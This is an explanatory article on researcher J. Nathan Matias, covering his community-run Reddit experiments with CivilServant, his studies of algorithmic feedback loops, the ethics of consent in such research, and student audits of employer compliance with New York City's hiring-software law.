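# J. Nathan Matias on citizen science and independent audits of AI systems

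## Who Matias is and how the argument for public research on technology took shape

J. Nathan Matias is a Guatemalan-American computer scientist and social scientist who studies how social media, recommendation systems and other AI products change what people do. He is an associate professor of communication at Cornell University, where he leads the Citizens and Technology Lab (CAT Lab), which he founded. In *About J. Nathan Matias*, he describes the work as organising "citizen behavioral science for a safer, fairer, more understanding Internet". He also co-founded the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends people who study technology companies, and is one of eleven authors of the book *Auditing AI* (2026). Technology companies constantly test their products on users, mostly in private, and Matias argues that the public should be able to run its own tests.

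Matias came to this work through literature as much as computing. His CV lists a joint degree in English literature and computer science from Elizabethtown College in 2005 and a second degree in English from Cambridge in 2008. As a student, he read the history and literature of early colonialism to try to make sense of his own background. In a Q&A with the Siegel Family Endowment, where he had been a research fellow, he connects that reading directly to his current work. Colonial governments imposed systems of data and administration on people who had little say in them, and some of those people learned to use the same tools to defend their rights. Matias sees technology companies similarly introducing systems into people's lives without their input.

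Around 2010 Matias joined SwiftKey, a London start-up whose phone keyboard predicted the next word a person would type. In *Book: Auditing AI*, he recalls that his first task was to work out how the company could tell when a new model was better than the last one, and when a model had gone wrong in harmful ways. That is still the basic problem of evaluating AI, though SwiftKey's evaluators worked for the company selling the product. He then went to the MIT Media Lab, where he took a master's degree in 2013 and a doctorate in 2017, spent two years at Princeton, and moved to Cornell in 2019. For 2026–27 he holds fellowships at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute and at Duquesne University. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Three Media Lab researchers and alumni named 2026–27 Harvard Radcliffe Institute Fellows*, his Radcliffe project is a "science of civil liberties" that consists of methods for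 studying and protecting basic freedoms in digital life.

### Citizen science, field experiments and audits

Citizen science is research in which members of the public help choose the questions, collect the data or interpret the results. In the most familiar kind, volunteers collect data, for example by counting birds, and professionals do the rest. CAT Lab gives volunteers a larger role. Nesta, a British innovation charity, describes the lab's academics working with an online community to set the research questions and design the experiment.

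A field experiment tests a change in a real setting by randomly choosing who receives it. For example, a hypothetical town library might want to know whether a text message reduces late returns. If the librarians send messages to the borrowers they think are most forgetful, those borrowers may still return more books late than everyone else, making the messages look useless or even harmful. Instead, the librarians take 400 borrowers and use a shuffled list to choose which 200 get a message. Both groups will then have roughly equal numbers of forgetful people, and of other kinds of people, including kinds the librarians never considered. If 30 borrowers in the messaged group return a book late and 50 in the other group do, the message is the likely reason, because shuffling alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 80 tries. With 20 borrowers in each group, the same percentages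 would mean 3 late returns against 5, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion.

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of how an automated system behaves, often done by outsiders without access to its code. An auditor might send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. An audit can show that a system treats people differently, but finding out whether a new rule or design would improve matters usually takes an experiment.

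### FollowBias and the Twitter harassment report

Matias's first attempt to test a remedy in the field grew out of the master's thesis, *Networked Tactics for Gender Representation in the News*. Journalists and other people with large Twitter followings influence who gets media attention, and many of them follow far more men than women without realising it. With the designer Sarah Szalavitz, Matias (2013) built *FollowBias*, an app that showed people the percentage of women among the accounts they followed and tracked whether they changed it. The app was based on a psychological theory that people who see a gap between their values and their conduct will try to close it.

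In *FollowBias*, Matias, Szalavitz and Zuckerman (2017) reported mixed results from two trials, one with 61 participants and one with 78. In the first, people who used the app were 45 percentage points more likely to increase the share of women they followed over one week. In the second, the researchers did not find an effect. Trials this small can easily miss a modest effect or show a large one by chance, so these two don't settle whether the app changes whom people follow.

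After FollowBias, which examined the habits of individuals, Matias's next project examined the decisions of a company. Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!), an advocacy group, had an arrangement with Twitter to review reports of harassment and send the serious ones to the company for special attention. Matias led a team that analysed what happened in *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson, Boesel and colleagues, 2015). WAM!'s reviewers received 811 reports, judged 317 to be genuine harassment and passed 161 to Twitter. The company acted on 55 percent of those, or about 89, and suspended the account in 70 cases.

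The 55 percent covers only cases that volunteers had already sifted and sent through a privileged channel, from people who had heard of WAM! and chosen to write to it, so it doesn't measure an ordinary user's chance of getting help. The project could follow individual complaints from the person who made them to the company's decision, which outsiders can rarely do. It also exposed a gap in the procedure. Twitter wanted links to the offending posts and did not accept screenshots, so if a harasser posted a threat and quickly deleted it, the target had no evidence the company would consider.

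Matias (2015), in *Auditing Twitter's Harassment Policies*, calls the project an "early audit" and credits it with stimulating interest in research that holds technology companies accountable. The project audited how a company's policy worked in practice rather than an algorithm. It also depended on Twitter's goodwill, because WAM! needed its relationship with the company to keep helping people.

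### The Reddit blackout and "civic labor"

The WAM! reviewers handled cases at all hours and became targets of harassment, and one dropped out with severe post-traumatic stress. Some critics said they were doing work Twitter should pay for, and others called them censors. In *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, Matias (2016) explains that he went to Reddit in the summer of 2015 while trying to make sense of these criticisms. Reddit is a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. Unpaid moderators run nearly all of them, writing the rules, removing posts and banning people.

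On 2 July 2015, a few weeks into the fieldwork, the moderators went on strike. Reddit had dismissed an employee who helped them run live question-and-answer sessions with well-known guests, while a session was under way. Moderators already felt that the company neglected them and left them with poor software. The strike shut 2,278 subreddits, cutting off millions of readers and the advertising revenue that came with them. Reddit conceded within hours, and its chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week later.

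Matias wanted to know why some communities joined and most did not. In *Going Dark* (2016), he compared the protesting communities with all 52,735 active subreddits, and added interviews and hundreds of public discussions from both sides. He developed the statistical models with the people they represented, a method he calls "participatory hypothesis testing". As he explains in the Social Media Collective's *How do users take collective action against online platforms* (2016), he posted ideas for the analysis in public Reddit threads and revised them with users until they agreed that the models fairly described their experience.

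One might worry that this lets interested parties mark their own work. Moderators could propose explanations, but they could not make the data from 52,735 subreddits agree with them, and not every expectation held. The most prominent forums, known as "defaults", had helped to organise and negotiate the protest, yet with other factors held constant they were no more likely to join than anyone else. Many of the moderators' explanations did find support:

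- Subreddits where moderation was heavier or riskier work joined more often, as did those with more moderators.
- Isolated subreddits joined less often. Moderators who took part in forums about Reddit itself were more likely to join.
- Moderators who were especially active within their own communities were less likely to shut them.

These are associations, since grievances and extra moderators weren't randomly assigned to subreddits. They fit the interviews, in which moderators described being torn between loyalty to other moderators and duty to their readers. One recipe-sharing forum closed in solidarity, then reopened in time for Independence Day parties and apologised for the outage.

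The idea of "civic labor" came from the same fieldwork. Scholars had mostly described moderators as unpaid workers for a company, civic leaders of a community, or a small clique guarding its own power. Matias argued that each description captures only one of a moderator's relationships. Moderators have to satisfy the company, their community and their fellow moderators, sometimes all at once, and the work consists largely of managing those demands. Matias states the underlying question, "What is the meaning of this work and who is it for?", in the later journal version, *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* (2019).

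The study also found that Reddit users were already doing public research, which matters to the argument for it. When people suspected the moderators of a large technology forum of censoring political topics, one user analysed the forum's history and published charts showing that discussion of surveillance had fallen sharply. Reddit sanctioned the forum, the press covered the story, and the moderators responsible left. Elsewhere, moderators answered complaints by publishing reports on their own decisions. Communities had questions, data and a use for the answers, but few could test whether a change in the rules would do any good.

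Matias carried out the Reddit study during an internship at Microsoft Research, a corporate laboratory, which is awkward given his insistence on independence from industry. But the laboratory had no evident stake in Reddit's dispute, and his insistence on independence came mostly in later years.

### Campbell's experimenting society and the dissertation

By 2016 Matias was arguing that well-meant policies need testing as much as suspect ones. *The Obligation To Experiment* (Ko, Mou and Matias, 2016) discusses Instagram's decision in 2012 to make hashtags promoting eating disorders unsearchable, after journalists and a charity had pressed for action. Research at Georgia Tech four years later suggested that the ban, which had looked like a victory for public health, may have made the problem worse. Ko and colleagues concluded that companies should test the effects of such measures.

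Even when a company runs experiments to protect its users, it is still experimenting on them. In a 2017 talk at MIT Comparative Media Studies, Matias pointed out that platforms already ran hundreds of undisclosed experiments a day on pricing and advertising. He looked for a democratic alternative in the work of earlier social scientists. The most important was the American psychologist Donald Campbell, whose essay "The Experimenting Society" circulated in photocopies from 1971 and appeared in print in 1998.

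Campbell imagined a society that would try out solutions to its problems, measure the results honestly and drop whatever failed. He had serious doubts about whether such a society could also be open in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, with members free to criticise and correct those who govern. According to AcaWiki's summary of the essay, *The Experimenting Society*, Campbell accepted the critic Jaromír Janoušek's complaint that experiments can treat citizens as passive recipients when they should be directing their own society. Forcing people into a treatment violates equality and consent, and hiding the experiment from them is also dishonest.

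Campbell's remedies read rather like a plan for what Matias later built. Local communities would test their own ideas and retest any they borrowed from elsewhere before relying on them. Campbell called this "contagious cross-validation" and imagined a hundred of these experiments in five years, with researchers checking one another's data. Participants would be "co-owners" of the findings, free to use them in political argument. People without professional training would also criticise the results, because those who know a place are often the best judges of what else might explain a change in it.

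Campbell also warned against using a measure to control the people it measures. Soviet-style nail factories produced too many large spikes when quotas were set by weight and too many small nails when quotas were set by number. He wanted numbers used temporarily, to compare programmes, and drawn from several imperfect indicators with different flaws.

Matias's dissertation, *Governing human and machine behavior in an experimenting society* (2017), uses Campbell's phrase in its title and takes up the problem he raised. Matias argued that anyone who can observe and intervene in other people's lives through software is in effect governing them, and that large-scale social experiments therefore need to be remade to follow democratic values. He spent time with hundreds of Reddit communities to learn how they governed themselves. He then designed CivilServant, software that communities used to run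 experiments on their own responses to harassment and misinformation. He credits the software to joint work with Merry Mou (*CivilServant Software*, 2017). The last part of the dissertation examines the role of the results in the communities' policy debates.

Its central claim is that experiments need not be scarce knowledge that strengthens experts. If communities can run experiments, there can be many more of them, and the public gains influence over the people and machines that govern its conversations. The Reddit study suggests that this is hardest when moderators speak for a community. During the blackout, one moderator in a network of allied subreddits held a vote, and members chose to join the protest. The network's central moderators dismissed the vote as the work of a "rogue faction" and kept everything open. So when moderators agree to an experiment on a community's behalf, it is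 fair to ask how far the community has agreed, especially given Campbell's demanding standard of individual participation and consent.

### The positions that followed

Matias has since defended three positions. The first is that people affected by a technology should help research it. In the Siegel Family Endowment interview, he describes creating ways for them "to understand, remake, and shape technology with the tools of science".

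The second is in the title of his 2023 *Nature* article, "Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together". Matias and Wright had already given the reason in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (2022), writing that adaptive algorithms both respond to behaviour and influence it, in ways nobody can yet reliably predict.

The third is that society needs evaluations of technology that do not depend on the industry that makes it. Matias himself stays independent of technology companies "to protect the integrity of my public voice".

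## Experiments run with online communities

Matias argues that communities can run sound experiments on the platforms they use without asking the company first. In CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet*, an account of a January 2018 meeting of moderators and researchers, he writes that the project's software "works without needing permission from tech companies".

Moderators already have most of the powers an experimenter needs. On Reddit they can pin a notice to the top of a discussion, remove comments and see a record of what other moderators have removed. Outside programs can do the same through Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets them request data from the site and send it instructions. A program therefore has enough access to run a test once a moderator gives it moderator privileges.

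### How a CivilServant experiment works

An experiment starts with a practical question from the moderators, such as whether posting the rules makes people follow them. Moderators and researchers then plan together what to change and what to measure. CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, an invitation to join new studies, asks communities to be open with their members throughout and to help interpret the results. Communities can end the experiment at any time.

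The Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) explains that the software checks the forum at regular intervals, saves what it finds and identifies each new discussion. It then randomly assigns that discussion to get the change or not, and posts the message if it does. It randomises in small blocks. In one experiment with three conditions, each block of 12 discussions had four in each condition, so a busy news day affected all three about equally.

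When the test ends, researchers analyse the data and report to the community, which discusses the findings in public and decides what to do. In *CivilServant* (2018), Matias and Mou describe two such cases on Reddit. The results influenced moderators' habits and community policies, and both communities and platforms later repeated experiments.

Researchers write the code for each experiment and do the statistics. The community's main powers are to choose the question, shape the test and act on the answer. In describing itself, the CivilServant project said only that it hoped any community would "in time" be able to set up an experiment alone.

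These experiments run "without permission" only in the sense that nobody at Reddit has to approve each one. They still depend on Reddit keeping its API open. Twitter restricted its API in early 2023, and Matias told the Siegel Family Endowment that this disrupted the work of hundreds of researchers, perhaps thousands. CivilServant, by contrast, has run almost continuously for nearly a decade.

The software has been used in fewer studies than its founders hoped. At the 2018 meeting, about 55 people, including moderators of 60 of the internet's largest communities, sketched ideas for the next 50 to 100 studies. By October 2025 the Citizens and Technology Lab listed 11 projects that had used the software, including work on the effects of thanking people online and of welcoming newcomers to Wikipedia. A project can contain several experiments, but this is still well short of Campbell's figure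 of a hundred in five years.

### Posting the rules in r/science

The best-known CivilServant experiment took place in r/science, a Reddit forum for discussing new research that had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. About 1,200 volunteer moderators reviewed tens of thousands of comments a week and removed roughly half of the comments from newcomers. The moderators wanted to know whether displaying the rules would help.

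Psychologists have found that signs about littering or smoking can change behaviour by telling people what others consider acceptable, so there was reason to expect that displaying a forum's rules might do the same. But the rules might also discourage newcomers from commenting, including those the forum would like to have. Alternatively, they might make people more willing to speak by showing that somebody was looking after the forum.

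For 29 days in August and September 2016, the software pinned a short message to some discussions but not others. The message listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice) and mentioned the 1,200 moderators, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The experiment measured whether newcomers' comments survived moderation. The moderators altered the forum's code so that they couldn't see which discussions had the message, since knowing might have affected their decisions.

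Matias (2016) reports the final results for 2,190 discussions and 18,264 newcomer comments in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, a post updated when the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. In these discussions, posting the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow them by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5 percent. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 percent on average, despite fears of a chilling effect.

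More participation also meant more work for moderators. Suppose a set of discussions without the message attracts 100 newcomer comments, of which moderators keep about 52 and remove 48. If both average effects apply, the same discussions with the message would attract 170, of which moderators would keep about 103 and remove 67. Moderators would therefore remove more comments, even though removals would be a smaller share of the total. In the first results report, Matias (2016) found a similar increase across all commenters, with removals up 36 percent in ordinary discussions. A forum that is short of moderators might reasonably decide not to use the message.

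The experiment in that first report originally covered 2,214 discussions, including 24 question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists. In those sessions, posting the rules unexpectedly cut newcomer comments by about 65 percent, a result the headline figures don't include. The published total of 2,190 discussions equals the original count minus those 24 sessions.

The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few sessions. The standard error Matias reports is compatible with a drop in comments of anywhere from about 10 to 86 percent, and he had not planned the comparison in advance. The sessions also used a different, longer message, which invited students and academics to display their credentials and may have made other people feel out of place. It may also have deterred people who were only there to collect votes, which the moderators might welcome.

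Still, r/science was already using that longer message before the experiment began. The moderators may have been driving newcomers away from conversations with scientists without knowing it, and they could find out only by leaving the message off some sessions. This is probably the study's best argument for letting communities experiment.

The main result has two limits. The software could detect only people who commented, so the improvement might come from individuals behaving better or from a different mix of people deciding to join in. The experiment also counted every kind of removed comment, which could include jokes. Although the 2019 paper has "preventing harassment" in its title, its main estimate doesn't measure how much harassment the message prevented.

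### Whether the result carries over

Matias says that a rule that works in r/science could fail in a forum for football fans, and he presents CivilServant as a way for communities to run their own tests "rather than take our word for it". The later call for volunteers sought forums to repeat the r/science experiment for the same reason.

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, found that newcomers to political subreddits adjust their behaviour until they nearly match the level of toxicity there, but go on posting toxic comments at their old rate in other political subreddits. This fits the idea that people respond to local norms, but it also suggests that a community can improve its members' conduct there without much changing how they behave elsewhere.

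*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. Some messages drew attention to social norms, much as the r/science notice did. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content.

This wasn't a replication of the r/science experiment, because participants saw a general message once, on entering an artificial platform, whereas r/science posted specific rules next to the conversation and had 1,200 people enforcing them. That difference may explain the results, since a notice could work because readers believe somebody will act on it. If so, a forum that copied the message without the moderators would get much less from it. Testing the same message in forums with strong and weak enforcement would help settle the question, and CivilServant was built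 to run that sort of study.

### Fact-checking and the ranking algorithm

The second major experiment studied software as well as people. Moderators of r/worldnews, a forum with over 14 million subscribers, had trouble with tabloid articles that readers often reported as inaccurate or sensational. They could ask readers to check these articles, but Reddit's ranking algorithm might treat the resulting activity as a sign of popularity and show the articles to more people.

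Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, reports what happened in 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017. The moderators drew up a list of unreliable publishers, including the *Daily Mail*, the *Sun* and the *New York Post*. When someone posted a link to one of them, the software randomly chose one of three conditions:

- In the fact-checking condition, a pinned message encouraged readers to look for further evidence and post links to it.
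- In the fact-checking and voting condition, the message also suggested voting down low-quality articles.
- In the control condition, the software did nothing.

Both messages made individual comments more likely to include a link to evidence. Matias estimates that the fact-checking message could produce 27 more such comments a day in a forum where these articles drew 494 comments daily. He did not assess the quality of the links.

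The figure of 27 holds only if the total number of comments stays the same, which is doubtful. Discussions with the fact-checking message averaged 12 comments, against 61 in the control group. A few enormous threads can cause such a gap, and an article that drops in the rankings will attract fewer comments. Still, a larger share of fact-checking comments in a much shorter discussion doesn't necessarily mean more fact-checking. However, an early analysis covered in Nieman Lab's *Reddit's r/worldnews community used a series of nudges to push users* (2017) found that the messages doubled the number of comments with links.

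Articles with the fact-checking message fell in Reddit's rankings, by as many as 25 places out of 300 when the effect was greatest. Reddit's first page tends to show fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size would hide an article from most readers. Matias and the community had expected fact-checking to push unreliable articles up the rankings, and the request for downvotes to dampen that rise.

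Before the experiment, Matias committed to comparing the best position each article reached within seven hours, and he found no effect he could distinguish from chance. The drop of 25 places comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 516 articles, which compared positions every four minutes. That makes the drop less certain, because a researcher who analyzes data a second way after the first has failed has more chances to find a pattern that isn't there.

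Matias thinks the planned test probably failed because articles in different conditions competed in the same ranking, so when one fell, another could rise. The later analysis adjusts for this. His explanation is possible, but the competition was probably slight, because only about 16 of these articles entered the experiment each day and an article that falls past another lifts it by a single place. A simpler explanation is that peak position is a crude measure of what happens to an article over seven hours. Either way, the ranking result is a promising finding that needs a new experiment designed to test it.

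Asking readers to downvote as well as fact-check had no discernible effect on the articles' rankings, even though this message and the one that asked only for fact-checking both lowered the articles' vote scores. The estimate for the voting condition was too imprecise to distinguish it from either the control group or the fact-checking condition, so the apparent difference between the two messages' effects on rankings may be noise.

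The fact-checking message most likely affected the rankings through votes. Reddit had published a partial, outdated version of its ranking code, which scored posts by their age and the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a lower vote score would mean a lower position. Matias could not see how individuals voted, so it remains unclear why a request for evidence would lower an article's vote score.

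### Studying people and algorithms together

Anyone could have worked out from Reddit's published code that fewer votes would lower an article's position, but not that a request for evidence would reduce the votes, because that depended on what readers did. Both Matias and the people who knew those readers best guessed wrong, which is the practical reason for testing an algorithm together with its users.

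*Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together* (Matias, 2023) makes the argument for a wider audience. It opens with a lawsuit then before the US Supreme Court, in which the father of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, sought to hold Google responsible for YouTube's recommendations of extremist videos. YouTube's algorithms choose videos based on what billions of users do, so nobody at the company picks each recommendation, and technologists struggle to prevent bad ones. Matias concludes that governing such systems requires a new science of how people and algorithms behave collectively.

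Matias and Lucas Wright had already argued that auditing a system for bias against particular groups is not enough. They say an adaptive algorithm is more like a mirror than a judge, because it reflects the behaviour around it.

Matias and Wright's main example is a list that Chicago police used to rank people for attention. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez had no criminal record, but his name went onto the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting. Immigration agents later detained him at home. Each police encounter fed new information into the ranking software, which gave higher priority to people with more police contact. That led to more encounters. Treating racial groups equally wouldn't have broken this loop. They point out that Chicago would be no better off if it overpoliced white neighbourhoods too.

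They also say that adaptive algorithms "cannot be tested for bias", which is too strong. Their own review cites research on advertising systems that show fewer job and housing opportunities to women and people of colour. Researchers can measure such a disparity at a given moment, but they can't assume that the system will behave the same way next month.

Matias and Wright identify six common patterns of feedback, which an impact assessment could look for:

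- **Reinforcing:** a personalised system makes someone's future behaviour more like their past behaviour.
- **Herding:** a system promotes what is already popular, so more people join in.
- **Suppressing:** a system learns to hide opportunities or opinions from some people, or to bury a minority's interests.
- **Clustering:** a system groups strangers who behave alike, such as patients with the same illness or people drawn to the same hate group.
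- **Dividing:** groups grow further apart and more hostile to each other.
- **Optimizing:** a system steers people towards someone else's goal, as when Uber nudges drivers to take fewer breaks.

Most of these effects can do good or harm. Herding spread the actor Jennifer Lawrence's stolen photographs across Reddit in 2014, and it also helped Black Lives Matter reach a national audience. Assessors therefore have to detect an effect, judge whether it is desirable, and say who is responsible and what those responsible should do. The last step is the hardest, because researchers know little about which interventions work. Matias and Wright give Instagram's ban on eating-disorder searches as an example.

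Experiments like the one in r/worldnews can supply some of that knowledge, but it may become outdated. Reddit changed its ranking system shortly after the study began, and Matias had to discard the first ten days of data. His paper appeared more than six years after the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that a message to readers can change what an algorithm does, but much weaker evidence of what the same message would do on Reddit now. Some scholars doubt that general knowledge about such systems is possible.

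Matias is more hopeful. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that people once thought drivers were too unpredictable for cars to be made safer, and pollution had too many interacting causes to manage. Careful observation and better theories solved much of both problems. The comparison is a little generous, because a software update can change an AI system overnight, unlike a car's brakes. If researchers can't repeat their experiments about as fast as companies change their products, they will mostly be learning about systems that no longer exist.

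### Experiments without individual consent

Participants in the two Reddit experiments were not individually asked for permission. Asking in advance is difficult when nobody knows who will join a discussion, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently. MIT's ethics committee waived individual consent for the r/worldnews experiment. Matias says that because of this waiver, he also sought the community's consent, after months of conversations with dozens of its leaders.

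There is a fair case for this, because moderators could have pinned the same messages to every discussion without asking anyone, and nobody would have called it research. Testing a message on some discussions first seems no worse for readers than posting it on all of them. But this argument justifies posting the messages better than it justifies collecting and analyzing people's comments. It also relies on moderators to speak for millions of subscribers, and the Reddit blackout showed that moderators and members sometimes disagree.

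Matias's second answer is debriefing, which means telling people after a study that they were in it. He debriefed r/science as a community, but most people who had commented in a discussion would probably never have seen the announcement. He then worked with Jonathan Zong, a researcher at MIT, on a way to reach participants individually. Zong's software, Bartleby, is named after the Herman Melville character who answers requests by saying he would prefer not to. According to MIT's *3 Questions*, Bartleby sends each participant to a website where they can see the data researchers collected about them, have it deleted, and give feedback. Zong and Matias tried it on thousands of people in studies on Twitter and Reddit.

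Bartleby makes it much harder for researchers to claim that debriefing is impractical. Deleting people's data comes fairly close to letting them refuse an observational study, but in an experiment they have already seen the message and perhaps acted on it. Bartleby also can't contact people who leave no record, such as those who read the r/science rules and decided not to comment, even though the experiment affected them as directly as anyone CivilServant recorded.

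*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) discusses giving people a choice before a study begins, either by asking for broad consent to future research on a platform or by publicising the study with a way to opt out. People who give broad consent know little about what they are agreeing to, and publicity protects only those who notice it.

Zong and Matias took up refusal more generally in *Data Refusal From Below* (2023), which treats it as a form of design. The paper argues that people who decline to be studied are helping to decide how data systems should work, and that researchers should do more than count them as missing data. This requires more of researchers than offering an opt-out button. It also raises the question, which community consent doesn't settle, of how many members would have to object before an experiment their moderators had approved should stop.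 The answer may not matter much for a pinned notice about the rules, but it would matter a great deal if a community wanted to test something that could seriously hurt people.

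## Audits from outside: New York's hiring law, political advertising and copyright notices

Reddit's moderators could run experiments because the site let them change what readers saw. But job applicants rarely learn whether software scored their application, and no employer has to let them test it. New York City tried to help by requiring employers to publish evidence about their hiring software. In autumn 2023, Matias and his colleagues had 155 students look for that evidence. The students found very little, and nobody outside the companies could tell why.

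### What the law requires

Employers use hiring software partly because they get so many applications. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. It gave these figures in a public comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the hiring rule page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Another commenter defended the software by pointing out that a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record for anyone to check.

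New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

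The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.22, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.22 divided by 0.30, or 0.73. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look.

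If three more women had advanced, their ratio would have been exactly 0.8. The results of a few applicants can therefore put an employer above or below that threshold. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke discrimination law, because the software may be measuring something the job requires.

For tools that score candidates without choosing among them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a serious disparity. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one of them almost never gets an interview.

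Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, though other discrimination laws would apply.

### How employers decide whether they are covered

The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rule narrows this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

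Two employers could use the same software to assess applicants, but the law might require only one of them to audit it. Suppose the first employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, and gives interviews and references 30 percent each. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the second employer gives the score and the interview 40 percent each, the law doesn't apply. Outsiders can't see these weights, and an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

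### Searching 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited the students for *Null Compliance* (2024) from a large communication and information science class at Cornell. The students received extra credit and an hour of training. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit reports and notices on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a determined job seeker might. They recorded anything that might count, and the researchers then checked it. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, surveyed the employers by email to ask what the students had missed. Twenty-six employers completed the survey, which turned up two more audit reports.

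The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

Even these low figures probably overstate how often employers in this group posted audits. A pilot search had already found reports from 14 employers, and the team added the pilot's employers to the pool of 511 from which it randomly drew the 391. A draw of that size would include, on average, about 11 of those 14, so many of the 18 reports probably came from employers the team already knew about. The rest of the pool was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the study provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

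The students' experience is stronger evidence about whether the law helps applicants. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. One company posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software wasn't an AEDT.

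An automated search might have found the files faster, but it wouldn't have shown that trained people given half an hour could hardly find them. The students did not apply for any jobs, though, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants by email or post, as the rule allows.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit report and can't tell why. The employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have chosen to keep its audit private, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look.

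Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, but outsiders can't tell them apart. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and all 23 may have been right.

The term describes what the public knows, so it doesn't excuse any particular employer or make every explanation equally likely. Later researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 used software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, so it would be surprising if nearly all of these companies fell outside the law. That is a reason for someone with legal powers to investigate, but it doesn't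 show which companies are in breach.

### Whether employers publish only the good results

The audits the students found were mostly favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in thirteen distinct reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results keep them private, though hiring software might be as fair as these audits suggest.

They have some evidence for this. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the software.

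Employers also had a financial motive to break the law. Wright and colleagues calculate that doing so could cost at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to federal regulators or a rejected applicant's lawyer. The researchers thought in 2024 that a discrimination case could cost far more, so a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the fine.

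A larger collection of audits complicates this account. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They analysed 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job, and found that 53 percent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because one audit can contain many ratios. A full audit under the city's rule has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the two combined. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate in the students' sample, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one. Real ratios aren't random in this way, but the calculation shows why a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

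The 53 percent figure still weakens the idea that employers publish only favorable results, since many posted results that a lawyer could use against them. The unpublished audits may be worse, but nobody can tell by how much without seeing them.

### Problems inside the published audits

A published ratio can also be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation if they report how many there were.

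To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates possible for each group. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and none advanced, and highest if they all belonged to it and all advanced.

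Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example didn't give their sex. The women's selection rate could be as low as 33 or as high as 83 out of 200. With the men's rate held at 0.30, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38.

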